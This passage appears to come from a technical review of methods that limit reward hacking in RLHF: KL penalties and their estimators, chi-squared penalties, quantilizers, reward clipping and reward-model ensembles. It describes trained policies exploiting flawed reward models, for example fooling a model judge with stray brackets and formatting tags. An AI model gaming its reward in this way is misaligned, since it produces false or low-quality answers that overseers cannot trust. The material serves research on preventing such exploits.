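The paper also describes how to predict the result of training by sampling answers from the reference policy, weighting each by exp(score/β), and taking the weighted average of their gold rewards. About a thousand samples per prompt were typically enough in its experiments, which used a single reward model for both the scores and the gold rewards. But a thousand samples would almost certainly miss a one-in-a-million exploit, so the prediction could look good at a value of β where the true optimum is terrible.

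The experiments also compared training with the theoretical limit, on summarization and on a safety task. Best-of-n came close to the highest possible reward at every KL divergence. PPO, DPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) fell well short, so part of their KL divergence must have come from changes that did not increase the reward. GRPO is a common algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same prompt. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test their formula for reward error experimentally.

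### Estimating the KL term

The simplest estimator of the KL divergence, K1, is the difference in log probabilities described earlier. For each sampled token it equals log(policy/reference), where each name stands for the probability that model gave the token. Another estimator, K3, is

reference/policy − 1 − log(reference/policy).

In the earlier example, the policy gave A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the reference policy gave 0.5 to each. K1 is 0.588 for A and −1.609 for B, while K3 is 0.143 for A and 2.391 for B. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, both average 0.368 nats, the correct KL divergence. Many developers prefer K3 because it is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample.

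An estimator of KL divergence can be correct on average and still push the policy the wrong way. Updating the policy's weights changes the average estimate by changing both the estimate for each answer and how often the policy gives that answer. Subtracting the estimate from the reward captures only the change in frequency, because training treats a reward as a fixed number, while adding it to the loss captures only the change in the estimates.

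For K1, the change in the estimates averages zero, because probabilities add up to 1 and raising one lowers others. K1 therefore gives the correct gradient when it is part of the reward. Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that K1 adds only random noise when it is in the loss, so on average it applies no penalty, whatever the value of β.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tried each combination on mathematics problems, using models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and values of β from 0.05 to 1.

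| Estimator and position | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable, with the best final accuracy |
| K1 in the loss | Zero on average | Unstable in many runs |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | Biased | Stable, but less accurate than K1 in the reward |

GRPO usually uses K3 in the loss. With the 7-billion-parameter model at β = 0.05, switching to K1 in the reward improved accuracy by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions that were not part of the training. All these runs used rewards that checked the final answer, so they measure how well each version trains a model, not how well it protects against a faulty reward model.

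Another repair is to use K2, half the square of the log ratio. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that K2 gives the correct gradient in the loss even though its average is wrong (0.285 in the example above). That result assumes the answers come from the current policy, but in large runs they often come from a slightly older version. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes reweighting K3 to correct for the difference.

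### Resetting the reference, and an alternative to the penalty

A fixed reference policy works less well in long training runs. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's earlier reasoning model, notes that a policy can end up very far from where it began over thousands of training steps. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), the KL term came to dominate the loss, and the policy's updates shrank. *Scaling Up RL* addressed this by periodically replacing the reference policy with a recent copy of the current one.

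In theory, resetting the reference policy to the trained policy after each round undoes the protection, because each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(reward/β) again. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) show in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that if every round reaches its optimum, i rounds have the same result as a single round with a penalty of β/i. With β = 0.5, the one-in-a-million exploit would reach 2.2% in the first round and 99.8% in the second, because the second round's reference policy would already give it once in 46 answers.

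In experiments, however, resetting the reference model usually helped. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and used a gold reward model to compare the results with reference summaries. A model with 1 billion parameters won 62% of comparisons after training with a fixed reference model and 78% with resets, and no value of β with a fixed reference model matched the resets. Resets also helped in two of the three other setups and made almost no difference in the third. They suggest that training for a long time between resets, even after the reward has stopped rising, settles the policy in a flat region, where small changes to its weights barely affect the reward. In their measurements, the reward model was also more accurate there.

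Gradient regularization aims directly for flat regions, where the score changes little as the weights change. It does this by subtracting a term proportional to the squared size of the reward's gradient. The idea is that an exploit often sits on a narrow peak in the proxy reward, whereas true quality varies more smoothly. On general instructions, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, a 3-billion-parameter policy won 44% of comparisons with no restraint, 53% with a KL penalty and 59% with gradient regularization alone.

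The supporting theory assumes that answers vary continuously, which text does not. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method may favour a region that is flat but wrong, although they saw no such case. A widespread misconception among raters could plausibly create one, since it would raise the scores of many similar answers.

### Training without a penalty

Developers of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, often drop the penalty. The reward for these models usually comes from checking the final answer against a known solution, which leaves fewer reward errors to exploit. Learning to reason at length also takes a policy far from its starting point, and the penalty slows this down. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in mathematics, while other subjects benefit from different strengths.

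Dropping the KL penalty has drawbacks even when the reward is reliable. *APO* (2025) compared training with and without the penalty in models that reason about images. Without it, the models learned faster at first, but then forgot earlier knowledge and did worse on general benchmarks. *Scaling Up RL* argues that the case for removing the penalty often applies to models fresh from pretraining, and that models that already follow instructions still benefit from keeping it.

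How much the penalty helps depends heavily on whether the policy can exploit flaws in the reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained the same models on grade-school mathematics with two kinds of reward. One used fixed rules to check the answer and its format. The other kept the format rule but used a small language model to judge correctness. The table gives true accuracy after training.

| Reward and policy size | No restraint | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
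|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, 0.5 billion parameters | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rules, 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Model as judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Model as judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When rules provided the reward, the penalty lowered the smaller policy's score by 8 points and made no real difference to the larger one's. When a model judged the answers, training without the penalty reduced the larger policy's score from 37.5% to almost zero. Policies trained this way had learned to exploit the judge with stray brackets and formatting tags. Learned approval is much closer to a model judge than to rules, so the success of reasoning models trained without a penalty is weak evidence for dropping it in RLHF.

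In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) argue that keeping a policy near its reference only limits how far it optimizes a faulty objective, and blocks useful improvements along with harmful ones. The formula for the optimal policy supports this. At any β, the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one rises with its proxy score. If the reward model scores a false answer above a true one, training therefore makes the false answer more likely relative to the true one, and a larger β only reduces the size of that shift. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that a penalty did about as much for the gold reward as stopping earlier.

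Their alternative changes the reward. They assume that the scores for each prompt could be wrong by up to some total amount, and look for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best one for whichever scores turn out to be right. In practice, this adds a bonus to some sampled answers, mainly those that score well but that the policy still rarely gives. The peak gold reward was 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. A more conventional robust method, which maximizes the lowest possible reward instead of minimizing the largest regret, reached only 0.79.

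But Wang and colleagues still start from the proxy's scores, and their method has no information about which of them are wrong, so it protects against errors in general. The KL penalty relies on a more specific assumption, that the worst errors are in answers the reference policy seldom gives. That assumption is reasonable for gibberish but not for a common misconception, which the reference policy may already repeat in one answer out of ten.

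## When does a KL penalty fail to protect?

A KL penalty can fail to stop a rare exploit if the exploit's proxy reward is high enough. The penalty limits how common the exploit becomes, because making a rare answer common takes a lot of KL divergence. But a policy that gives the exploit only once in a thousand answers can still raise its average proxy reward a great deal while the KL divergence stays small. Whether such exploits exist depends on how quickly errors in the proxy reward become rarer as they get larger.

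### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−ax) with a > 0, and light-tailed otherwise. The normal distribution is light-tailed, and a normally distributed error exceeds 10 standard deviations about once in 10^23 answers. An error that follows a power law, with a 1/x³ chance of exceeding x, is heavy-tailed. It exceeds 10 once in a thousand answers and 1,000 once in a billion.

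*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines error as the proxy reward minus the answer's true value, so it includes both reward-model error and rater error. For RLHF, the paper proves that if this error makes the proxy reward heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target reward, however high, and any limit on KL divergence, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

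The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a threshold t and a number c, and raise the total probability of all answers that score above t to c/t. Each of these answers earns more than t, so together they add at least about c to the average reward. The KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) × log( (c/t) / P(score above t) ),

where P is the probability under the reference policy. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the whole expression shrinks towards zero as t increases. The table applies this to the 1/x³ power law.

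| Threshold t | Share of answers above t, before | After | Gain in average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | At least 10 | 0.15 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10^18 | 0.001% | At least 10 | 0.0003 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10^18 | 0.1% | At least 1,000 | 0.034 |

If the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising their average by 10 would take at least 50 nats.

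Kwa and colleagues also proved that a small KL divergence can barely move the average of a light-tailed quantity. So if true value is light-tailed, it stays near the reference policy's level while the proxy reward grows without limit, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. A model that writes texts of limited length can produce only finitely many of them, so their scores have a maximum, but the theorem still matters in practice if the scores follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to very large values.

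The opposite result holds when error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit. The average true value of the optimal policy then grows without limit as β falls towards zero. Because error and true value are independent, the factor exp(error/β) in the formula for the penalized optimum does not change the distribution of true value. If both are normal with a variance of 1, the average true value rises by 1/β, which is 2 at β = 0.5 and 10 at β = 0.1. The only harm from the error is that it uses up half of the KL divergence.

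The tails of the error distribution also matter when a developer keeps only the answers that score above a threshold and then raises the threshold. If the errors are independent of true value, the average true value of the remaining answers falls back to the average for all answers when the errors are heavy-tailed enough, and grows without limit when they are light-tailed enough.

Independence is a strong assumption, and light tails do not help much without it. In a counterexample from the paper, true value is normally distributed, and the proxy makes errors only on answers whose true value is within one standard deviation of the average. Those errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value, but they are large enough that almost all the highest proxy scores go to these answers. However high the threshold on the proxy score, the average true value of the answers above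 it never gets much beyond one standard deviation above the overall average.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, on 30,000 strings of random tokens. They also tested the larger model on 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normal, as did the larger model's scores for the Llama texts. The larger model's scores for random strings were harder to classify but consistent with a light tail.

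Random samples seldom reach the far end of a tail, so the researchers also searched for token strings that the larger model would score as highly as possible. The best string scored only about 2.2, and the Llama model would generate it with probability about e^−1,340. A policy that used this string in 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the Llama model but would gain less than 0.03 in average reward. That is about 500 nats per point of reward, compared with at most 0.015 in the first row of the table. Picking the best of many ordinary answers would gain far more reward for the same KL divergence.

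These tests suggest that catastrophic Goodhart does not explain failures in current reward models of this kind, although the researchers note that a stronger search might find higher scores. They also measured only the proxy reward, and its light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that its errors are light-tailed too.

If errors were light-tailed and independent of true value, the theorem would rule out the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, because answers with extreme errors may have features that people dislike. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

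Even with heavy-tailed errors, the theorem proves only that bad policies exist, not that training will find them. The researchers expect that with a fixed β, proxy reward and KL divergence would more likely both grow, and true value might too. They are more worried about developers who cap the KL divergence or adjust β to keep the divergence at a target. Under a cap, training can make a policy's existing extreme exploit more severe and stay within the limit by lowering the quality of the policy's other answers.

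In an early version posted online, the authors wrote that it could be impossible to tell such a policy from the reference policy by observing its answers. A reader objected that training would have to sample the extreme answers to reinforce them, and that their enormous rewards would make them easy to spot. The authors changed "impossible" to "difficult" and said they were mainly concerned about future training methods that optimize better, perhaps in ways that people can't inspect. The objection seems right for a model trained with PPO or GRPO, and logging the highest rewards in each batch is a simple precaution.

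Another reader asked what happens if true value is heavy-tailed as well. The authors replied that almost anything could happen, because KL divergence puts practically no limit on the average of a heavy-tailed quantity. They expected errors to have the heavier tail, since reward hacking often produces very high scores, but they had no proof.

### Concentrating the change in a few tokens

For a language model, the KL divergence of a whole answer is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. The policy can therefore stay close to the reference policy almost everywhere and change a lot in the few places that affect the reward. Suppose the reference policy gives a word a probability of 1% at one point in a 300-token answer, and training makes that word almost certain. The total divergence is 4.6 nats, but the average is only 0.015 nats per token, even if that word turns a true claim into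 a false one.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, studied an extreme case, in which models learn mathematics without an answer key. The model attempts each problem several times, and attempts that reach the most common final answer earn the reward. GRPO's usual KL penalty, K3, is never negative at any token, so changing the reasoning adds to the penalty at many more tokens than changing only the final answer. The reward depends only on the final answer, so according to their lemma, training favours changing the answer rather than the reasoning.

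In one set of experiments, KL divergence rose sharply on answer tokens but much more slowly on reasoning tokens. After prolonged training, the policy's attempts all agreed on trivial answers and accuracy was close to zero, yet the overall KL divergence was still low. Training remained stable when the researchers blocked updates to the answer tokens and collapsed again when they removed the block.

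The lemma applies only to majority-vote rewards combined with this penalty, and its proof is informal. The proof compares how many tokens change but doesn't calculate how much divergence each change requires. The result does not carry over directly to a learned reward model, which scores the whole text. In RLHF, a policy can concentrate its changes more when a few words determine more of the score.

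### When the reference policy is only an imitation

The KL penalty keeps a policy close to the reference policy, but developers usually place their trust in the people whose writing the reference policy learned to imitate. Cohen and colleagues point out that a policy can be close to an imitation without being close to the original. Suppose the trusted people never take some harmful action, and the reference policy takes it 0.5% of the time. The reference policy is still a good imitation, because the KL divergence of the trusted people from it is only 0.005 nats. A trained policy that also takes the action 0.5% of the time has zero KL divergence from the reference policy, but its KL divergence from the trusted people is infinite.

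Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that gives every computable hypothesis about how the trusted people behave a prior weight of 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of the program that expresses the hypothesis, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. According to the theorem, once something happens that has never happened in the data, some policy earns nearly the highest possible reward while its total KL divergence from the imitator stays below a fixed bound. The bound depends on the length of the program needed to describe the reward, the new event, and a number based on the target reward and the history so far, but not on how safely the trusted people behave.

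The proof takes any hypothesis about the trusted people and adds the clause "after the new event, do whatever maximizes the reward". If the clause adds 20 bits to the program (an illustrative figure), the new hypothesis starts with about a millionth of the original's weight. The two predict the same behaviour until the event occurs, so earlier data cannot change that ratio. The imitator must therefore give the switch to reward-maximizing behaviour a probability of about one in a million. Switching adds about 14 nats of KL divergence, and continuing to maximize reward afterwards adds almost nothing.

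More data helps very slowly. It leaves fewer events unprecedented, but simple new ones keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

No real language model is an imitator of this kind, so the researchers tested whether the mechanism appears in practice, using the simulated teacher that learned to say nothing when its KL budget was 20 nats. With only 10 nats, the teacher could not stay silent throughout, but it used nearly the whole budget to move in that direction. A policy can adopt a pattern within a 10-nat budget if the reference model produces it about once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly say nothing to a student who was opening up. If they are right, the trained teacher was further from real teachers than from the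 model that imitates them.

GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the untrained model's conversations to the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time and to the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time. Making the conversations longer without increasing the budget did not make silence rarer, so the researchers advise developers to watch the total KL divergence instead of the average per token. The experiment did not test one step of the theory, that policies with nearly the highest reward are simple to describe, because silence is simple regardless of the reward it earns.

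To fix this, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the set contains the true hypothesis, every policy is at least as far from this imitator as from the trusted people, so limiting a policy's distance from the imitator also limits its distance from the trusted people. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a human for help with the remaining probability. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses.

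### Chi-squared penalties

Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities, instead of its logarithm:

χ²(policy ‖ reference) = Σ policy(y) × policy(y)/reference(y) − 1.

For the policy in the first row of the earlier table, 1% of answers were of a kind that the reference policy gave once in a billion times. Its KL divergence from the reference policy was only 0.15 nats, but its chi-squared divergence was about 100,000.

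The χ² divergence of a policy from the reference policy limits how much less accurate a reward model can be on that policy's answers. If the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's answers is ε, its average error on the other policy's answers is at most ε × √(1 + χ²), whereas no such bound exists for KL divergence.

Subtracting β/2 times the chi-squared divergence from the reward means an answer's probability can grow by a factor of at most about 1 + reward/β, instead of exp(reward/β). At β = 0.3, the one-in-a-million exploit rises to only about 18 in a million answers, compared with 95% of answers under a KL penalty. The chi-squared penalty would limit an equally rare brilliant answer just as much. It is less effective against common errors. At β = 0.5, the false reassurance about the two medicines still rises from 10% to 28% of answers, compared with 45% under a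 KL penalty.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this into a guarantee about true reward. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward on the reference policy's answers, and measure each gain in standard deviations of the reward concerned. Then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × ( proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²) ).

With a correlation ρ of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If the divergence were 4, the lower bound would be −0.25, so the policy might be worse than the reference policy. The guarantee does not ensure that any policy has a positive bound. Developers also need to know ρ, which they can estimate only by measuring the true reward on a sample of answers. If they use the usual raters for this, the raters' errors are treated as part of the true reward.

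In their language-model experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model's score as the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty gave 16.94, a difference smaller than the variation between KL runs.

The effect was much larger in a simulation of insulin dosing, where small changes in each dose add up to very different glucose levels. With either kind of divergence, penalizing differences in the choice of dose gave no improvement over the reference policy, while penalizing differences in both the situations the policy reached and its choices there cut the shortfall by about a third. The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but not for an agent that takes many steps.

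Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply the idea to DPO. Their method, χPO, adds the probability ratio to its logarithm in DPO's formula, which amounts to adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. They prove that, with β set suitably, the trained policy falls short of any comparison policy by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of preference comparisons and C is the comparison policy's average probability ratio. The trained policy can therefore compete with any policy that the data cover well. The proof assumes that raters choose according to the true reward, with only the randomness of the Bradley–Terry formula, so it does not cover errors caused by raters' false beliefs.

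The test of χPO used Reddit summaries, a 1-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won against a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

With ordinary settings, the two methods performed about equally well. A badly chosen β or too much training harmed χPO much less, although at β = 0.05 it still got worse with more training passes.

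### Quantilizers and bounded rewards

A quantilizer puts a hard limit on how much more likely any answer can become than under the reference policy. Jessica Taylor proposed it in work announced in *New paper* (2015) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's answers by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction q in proportion to their original probabilities. No answer becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times the reference policy's. With q = 1%, an exploit that the reference policy produces once in a million answers appears at most once in 10,000 on average. *when to use quantilization*, an online essay, describes Taylor's result that no other policy under the same limit earns a higher expected proxy reward.

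Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, because the chance that an answer appears among n draws is at most n times its original probability. Best-of-100 and a quantilizer with q = 1% can therefore each make an answer at most 100 times as likely as it was under the reference policy. This limit protects less when the reference policy often gives bad answers. If one in ten of its answers contains the false reassurance about the medicines and those answers score highest, a quantilizer with q = 10% will return only those answers.

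Another fix is to bound the reward, for instance by clipping every score to a range of width B. A bounded reward cannot be heavy-tailed, and the average proxy reward can rise by at most B × √(KL/2). With a range of 10 points, a KL divergence of 0.15 nats allows a rise of at most about 2.7 points, however extreme the original scores were. The bound has to apply to each answer's reward. Kwa and colleagues warn that squashing only the average reward makes things worse, because once that average is high, the best way to improve the objective is to reduce the KL divergence, which leads to the policies in their theorem.

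Clipping works well when extreme scores are mostly mistakes, but in some tasks they are accurate. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, for example, and a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to prefer a bad loss to a ruinous one. Clipping also leaves the order of scores within the range unchanged, so a false answer that scores slightly above a true one still earns more reward.

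## How do reward-model ensembles work, and how much do they help?

An ensemble tries to correct wrong scores, while penalties and clipping only limit how far a policy can exploit them. Developers train several reward models on the same preference comparisons and combine their scores into one, on the assumption that disagreement suggests error. The models learn much the same thing where the comparisons clearly show what people like. On answers unlike any in the comparisons, each model's score depends on chance differences in training, so an answer that exploits a flaw in one model will often get ordinary scores from the others.

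The simplest way to get different models is to change only the random seed. Each member starts as a copy of the same pretrained language model, but the seed changes the starting values of the small layer that outputs the score and the order in which the member trains on the comparisons. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) built their ensembles this way in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, training every member on all the comparisons.

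### Combining the scores

If an ensemble has J members with scores r₁ to r_J, there are three common ways to combine them:

mean: m = (r₁ + … + r_J) / J

minimum: the lowest of r₁, …, r_J

variance-penalized score: m − λ × V, where V = ((r₁ − m)² + … + (r_J − m)²) / J.

V is the variance of the members' scores, which measures how much they disagree, and λ sets how much that disagreement lowers the combined score. In this invented example, five members score a sound answer and an exploit, with λ set to 0.5.

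| | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.004 | 0.998 |
| Exploit | 5.0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 3.62 | −0.61 |

One member overrates the exploit so badly that the exploit still has the higher mean score. The sound answer has the higher minimum score, and taking the minimum protects against an exploit as long as at least one member does not overrate it. The sound answer also has the higher variance-penalized score, as it would for any λ above about 0.06.

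The members' scores need a common zero point, because the Bradley–Terry formula fixes only the differences between scores. If the fifth member scored every answer 3 points lower, its predicted preferences would be the same, but its score would be the minimum for both answers, so the other four members would have no effect.

The exploit's variance-penalized score of −0.61 is lower than the score from any member. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, explain why this can happen. They derive all three rules from one formula:

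combined score = −β × log( average of exp(−r/β) over the members ).

The formula gives the lowest average score that an imaginary opponent could produce by shifting weight towards the lowest-scoring members, with a penalty of β for each nat of KL divergence from equal weights. A very large β gives the mean, and a β near zero gives the minimum. If the members' scores are normally distributed, the result is exactly the mean minus V/(2β), so β = 1 corresponds to λ = 0.5. The exploit's scores are far from normally distributed, and the full formula gives 0.46 for them at β = 1, which is still well below the sound answer's 0.998.

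Hahami and colleagues propose using the KL penalty's β in this formula, so that λ = 1/(2β) and needs no separate tuning. They acknowledge that the two numbers serve different purposes and need not be equal. Coste and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.01 in their main reinforcement learning runs. The rule would give λ = 50 for that weight, but they report using values of 0.1 and 0.5. A λ of 50 would also multiply a very imprecise estimate, because a variance estimated from five members has a typical error of about 71%.

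Designers also have to choose a cautious rule for combining the members' scores. The Bayesian reading of the KL penalty implies averaging exp(r/β) over the members, which would make disagreement raise the combined score. At β = 1, the exploit would score 3.42.

### What five reward models achieved

Coste and colleagues adapted Gao and colleagues' experiment to open models. Their gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and the proxy reward models in the main experiments had 44 million. The gold model labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. Human raters often disagree on roughly a quarter of comparisons, so they also made a version of the data with 25% of the labels wrong. They then optimized against a single proxy or an ensemble of five, using best-of-n with up to 12,500 draws (about 8.4 nats) or 3,000 steps of PPO.

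In best-of-n sampling, the final gold reward with ensembles was about 30% higher than the average for single reward models when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. Optimizing the ensemble's minimum score or its variance-penalized score led to no overoptimization in either case, but optimizing its mean score did when the labels were noisy.

These percentages depend on where zero falls on the gold scale, so win rates are easier to interpret. With noisy labels, the answers chosen by the minimum had a higher gold score than a single model's choice 58.3% of the time. The variance-penalized score did about as well, at 58.2%, and reached 73.8% when the proxies had 1.3 billion parameters.

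In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, using the ensemble's minimum or variance-penalized score reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated the rest, with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to avoid overoptimization, which lowered its gold reward considerably. The ensembles were probably responsible for most of the protection, because a weight of 0.01 is a weak constraint. At that weight, the formula for the penalized optimum lets a one-in-a-million exploit reach half of all answers with an advantage of only 0.14 points. With the same small penalty, the ensembles' gold reward also held up over a longer run of 10,000 steps, so the researchers argued that ensembles make early stopping unnecessary.

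With noisy labels, disagreement among the members grew by about 2.5 times during training when the policy trained on their mean reward, but by only about 20% with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. This matches the theory, because a policy that trains on the mean can gain reward from answers that one member overrates, and the penalty removes that gain.

An ensemble also spares developers from having to pick the right reward model. When Coste and colleagues optimized against each member separately, some overoptimized, but the one with the highest validation loss did not. Developers relying on validation results would have had no reason to choose that model.

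The sample answers suggest a limit to the gains. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model repeated several times that the airport was a major hub. The four ensemble answers, which used the minimum or the variance-penalized score with either best-of-n or PPO, were more readable and all named Seattle–Tacoma. But they gave its distance as 10.7, 23.7, 43 and 70 miles, so at least three were wrong. The policy was small and may not have learned the distance, but the ensembles did not prevent made-up distances.

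### Do more members help?

In these experiments, going from three members to four brought a noticeable improvement, and going from four to five usually made little difference. If each training run is an independent draw from all possible runs, a member's score is the average over all possible runs plus its own deviation. Averaging the scores of J members partly cancels these deviations, and a theorem gives the typical deviation of the mean as 1/√J times that of one member, or 45% with five members and 22% with twenty.

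Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the same rate holds for the trained policy. As J grows, the gold reward of the penalized optimum approaches what the policy would earn if it were trained on the average over all possible runs, and the expected gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√J. The proof assumes that all scores are bounded.

An infinitely large ensemble would be as good as training on the gold reward itself only if its members were unbiased, meaning that their average over all possible training runs equals the gold reward. If runs overrate an answer by 1 point on average, the mean of a million members will overrate it by about 1 point too. Unbiasedness is doubtful in practice because developers usually fine-tune all the members from the same base model, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that such members share errors.

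The theorem also does not show how many members an ensemble needs. The bound behind it contains a factor that can be as large as exp(2B/β)/β if all scores lie between −B and B. With B = 1, that is 109 at β = 0.5 and almost 5 billion at β = 0.1. These are worst-case values, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no experiments to see how close real ensembles come to them.

The minimum, by contrast, keeps falling as the ensemble grows. If the members' errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the minimum is on average 1.16 below the true score with five members and 1.87 below with twenty. Adding members therefore makes this rule more pessimistic without making its estimate of the score more accurate.

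### Cheaper ensembles

A full ensemble keeps several reward models in memory and runs all of them on every answer. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) instead used one shared network with three small output layers, or heads, and took the lowest of the three scores. This reached a gold reward similar to that of a full ensemble of three, in tests with a policy and proxies of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6.7 billion. The shared network used less memory and needed one pass through the training data instead of three.

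Heads on a shared network use the same features of an answer, so their scores can differ only because they weight those features differently. Ahmed and colleagues note that earlier work on summarization found only a weak link between such differences and actual error. They suspect that the task matters, since their own prompts were general instructions. They also suggest that three heads may be best, because more could add noise rather than useful variety.

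Low-rank adapters (LoRA) let ensemble members differ more. The members share one frozen network, and each adds a small set of trainable weights to its layers. This saves memory, but every adapter still has to score every answer. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) warn in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* that this can become a serious bottleneck.

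Averaging the members' weights into a single model avoids the extra compute of scoring with several. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) do this with fine-tuned reward models in *WARM*. It can work because models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network usually stay close enough that averages of their weights also perform well. But the averaged model gives only one score, with no measure of disagreement. If averaging weights acts roughly like averaging scores, it would also dilute the exploit in the five-member example without rejecting it, as the mean does.

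### Uncertainty from a single reward model

A single reward model can also estimate its own uncertainty. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and its last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of them. A Bayesian reward model keeps a probability distribution over these last-layer weights instead of one fixed set, so every answer gets an average score and a variance with little extra computation. Hahami and colleagues find this attractive because each answer's score then has a normal distribution, the case where their formula and the variance penalty agree exactly. They caution that the variance is useful only if it reflects how uncertain the score really is. This is harder to achieve with ordinary training data, where a 51% preference and a 99% preference get the same label.

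Zhang and colleagues compute the uncertainty of an answer with embedding e as

b × √( eᵀ M⁻¹ e ),

where M summarizes the embeddings of all the answers in the training comparisons and b is a constant. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and M were 100 for the first, which is common in the training data, and 1 for the second, which is rare. An answer with embedding (1, 0) would have an uncertainty of 0.1b, and one with (0, 1) would have an uncertainty of b, ten times as much. The supporting theorem assumes an infinitely wide network, but in a test with a gold reward model this uncertainty did rise as the proxy reward pulled away from the gold reward. The disagreement among three smaller reward models tracked that gap less well, especially on summaries, and adding two more members didn't help.

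A method called AdvPO uses this uncertainty. During training, it searches a plausible range of last-layer weights for the reward model to find those that give the policy's answers the lowest average reward, then trains the policy to score well under those weights. It also measures the policy's reward relative to a set of acceptable reference answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that AdvPO won and lost, as judged by GPT-4 and human labellers. The rest were ties.

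| Opponent | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with one reward model | 31–20 | 75–18 |
| PPO with reference answers | 35.5–25 | 55–39 |
| Same uncertainty, as a penalty on each answer | 36–24.5 | 67–30 |
| Ensemble of three smaller reward models | 43–30.5 | 77–20 |
| Ensemble of five adapters | 65.5–19 | 84–16 |
| AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5–30.5 | 74–17 |

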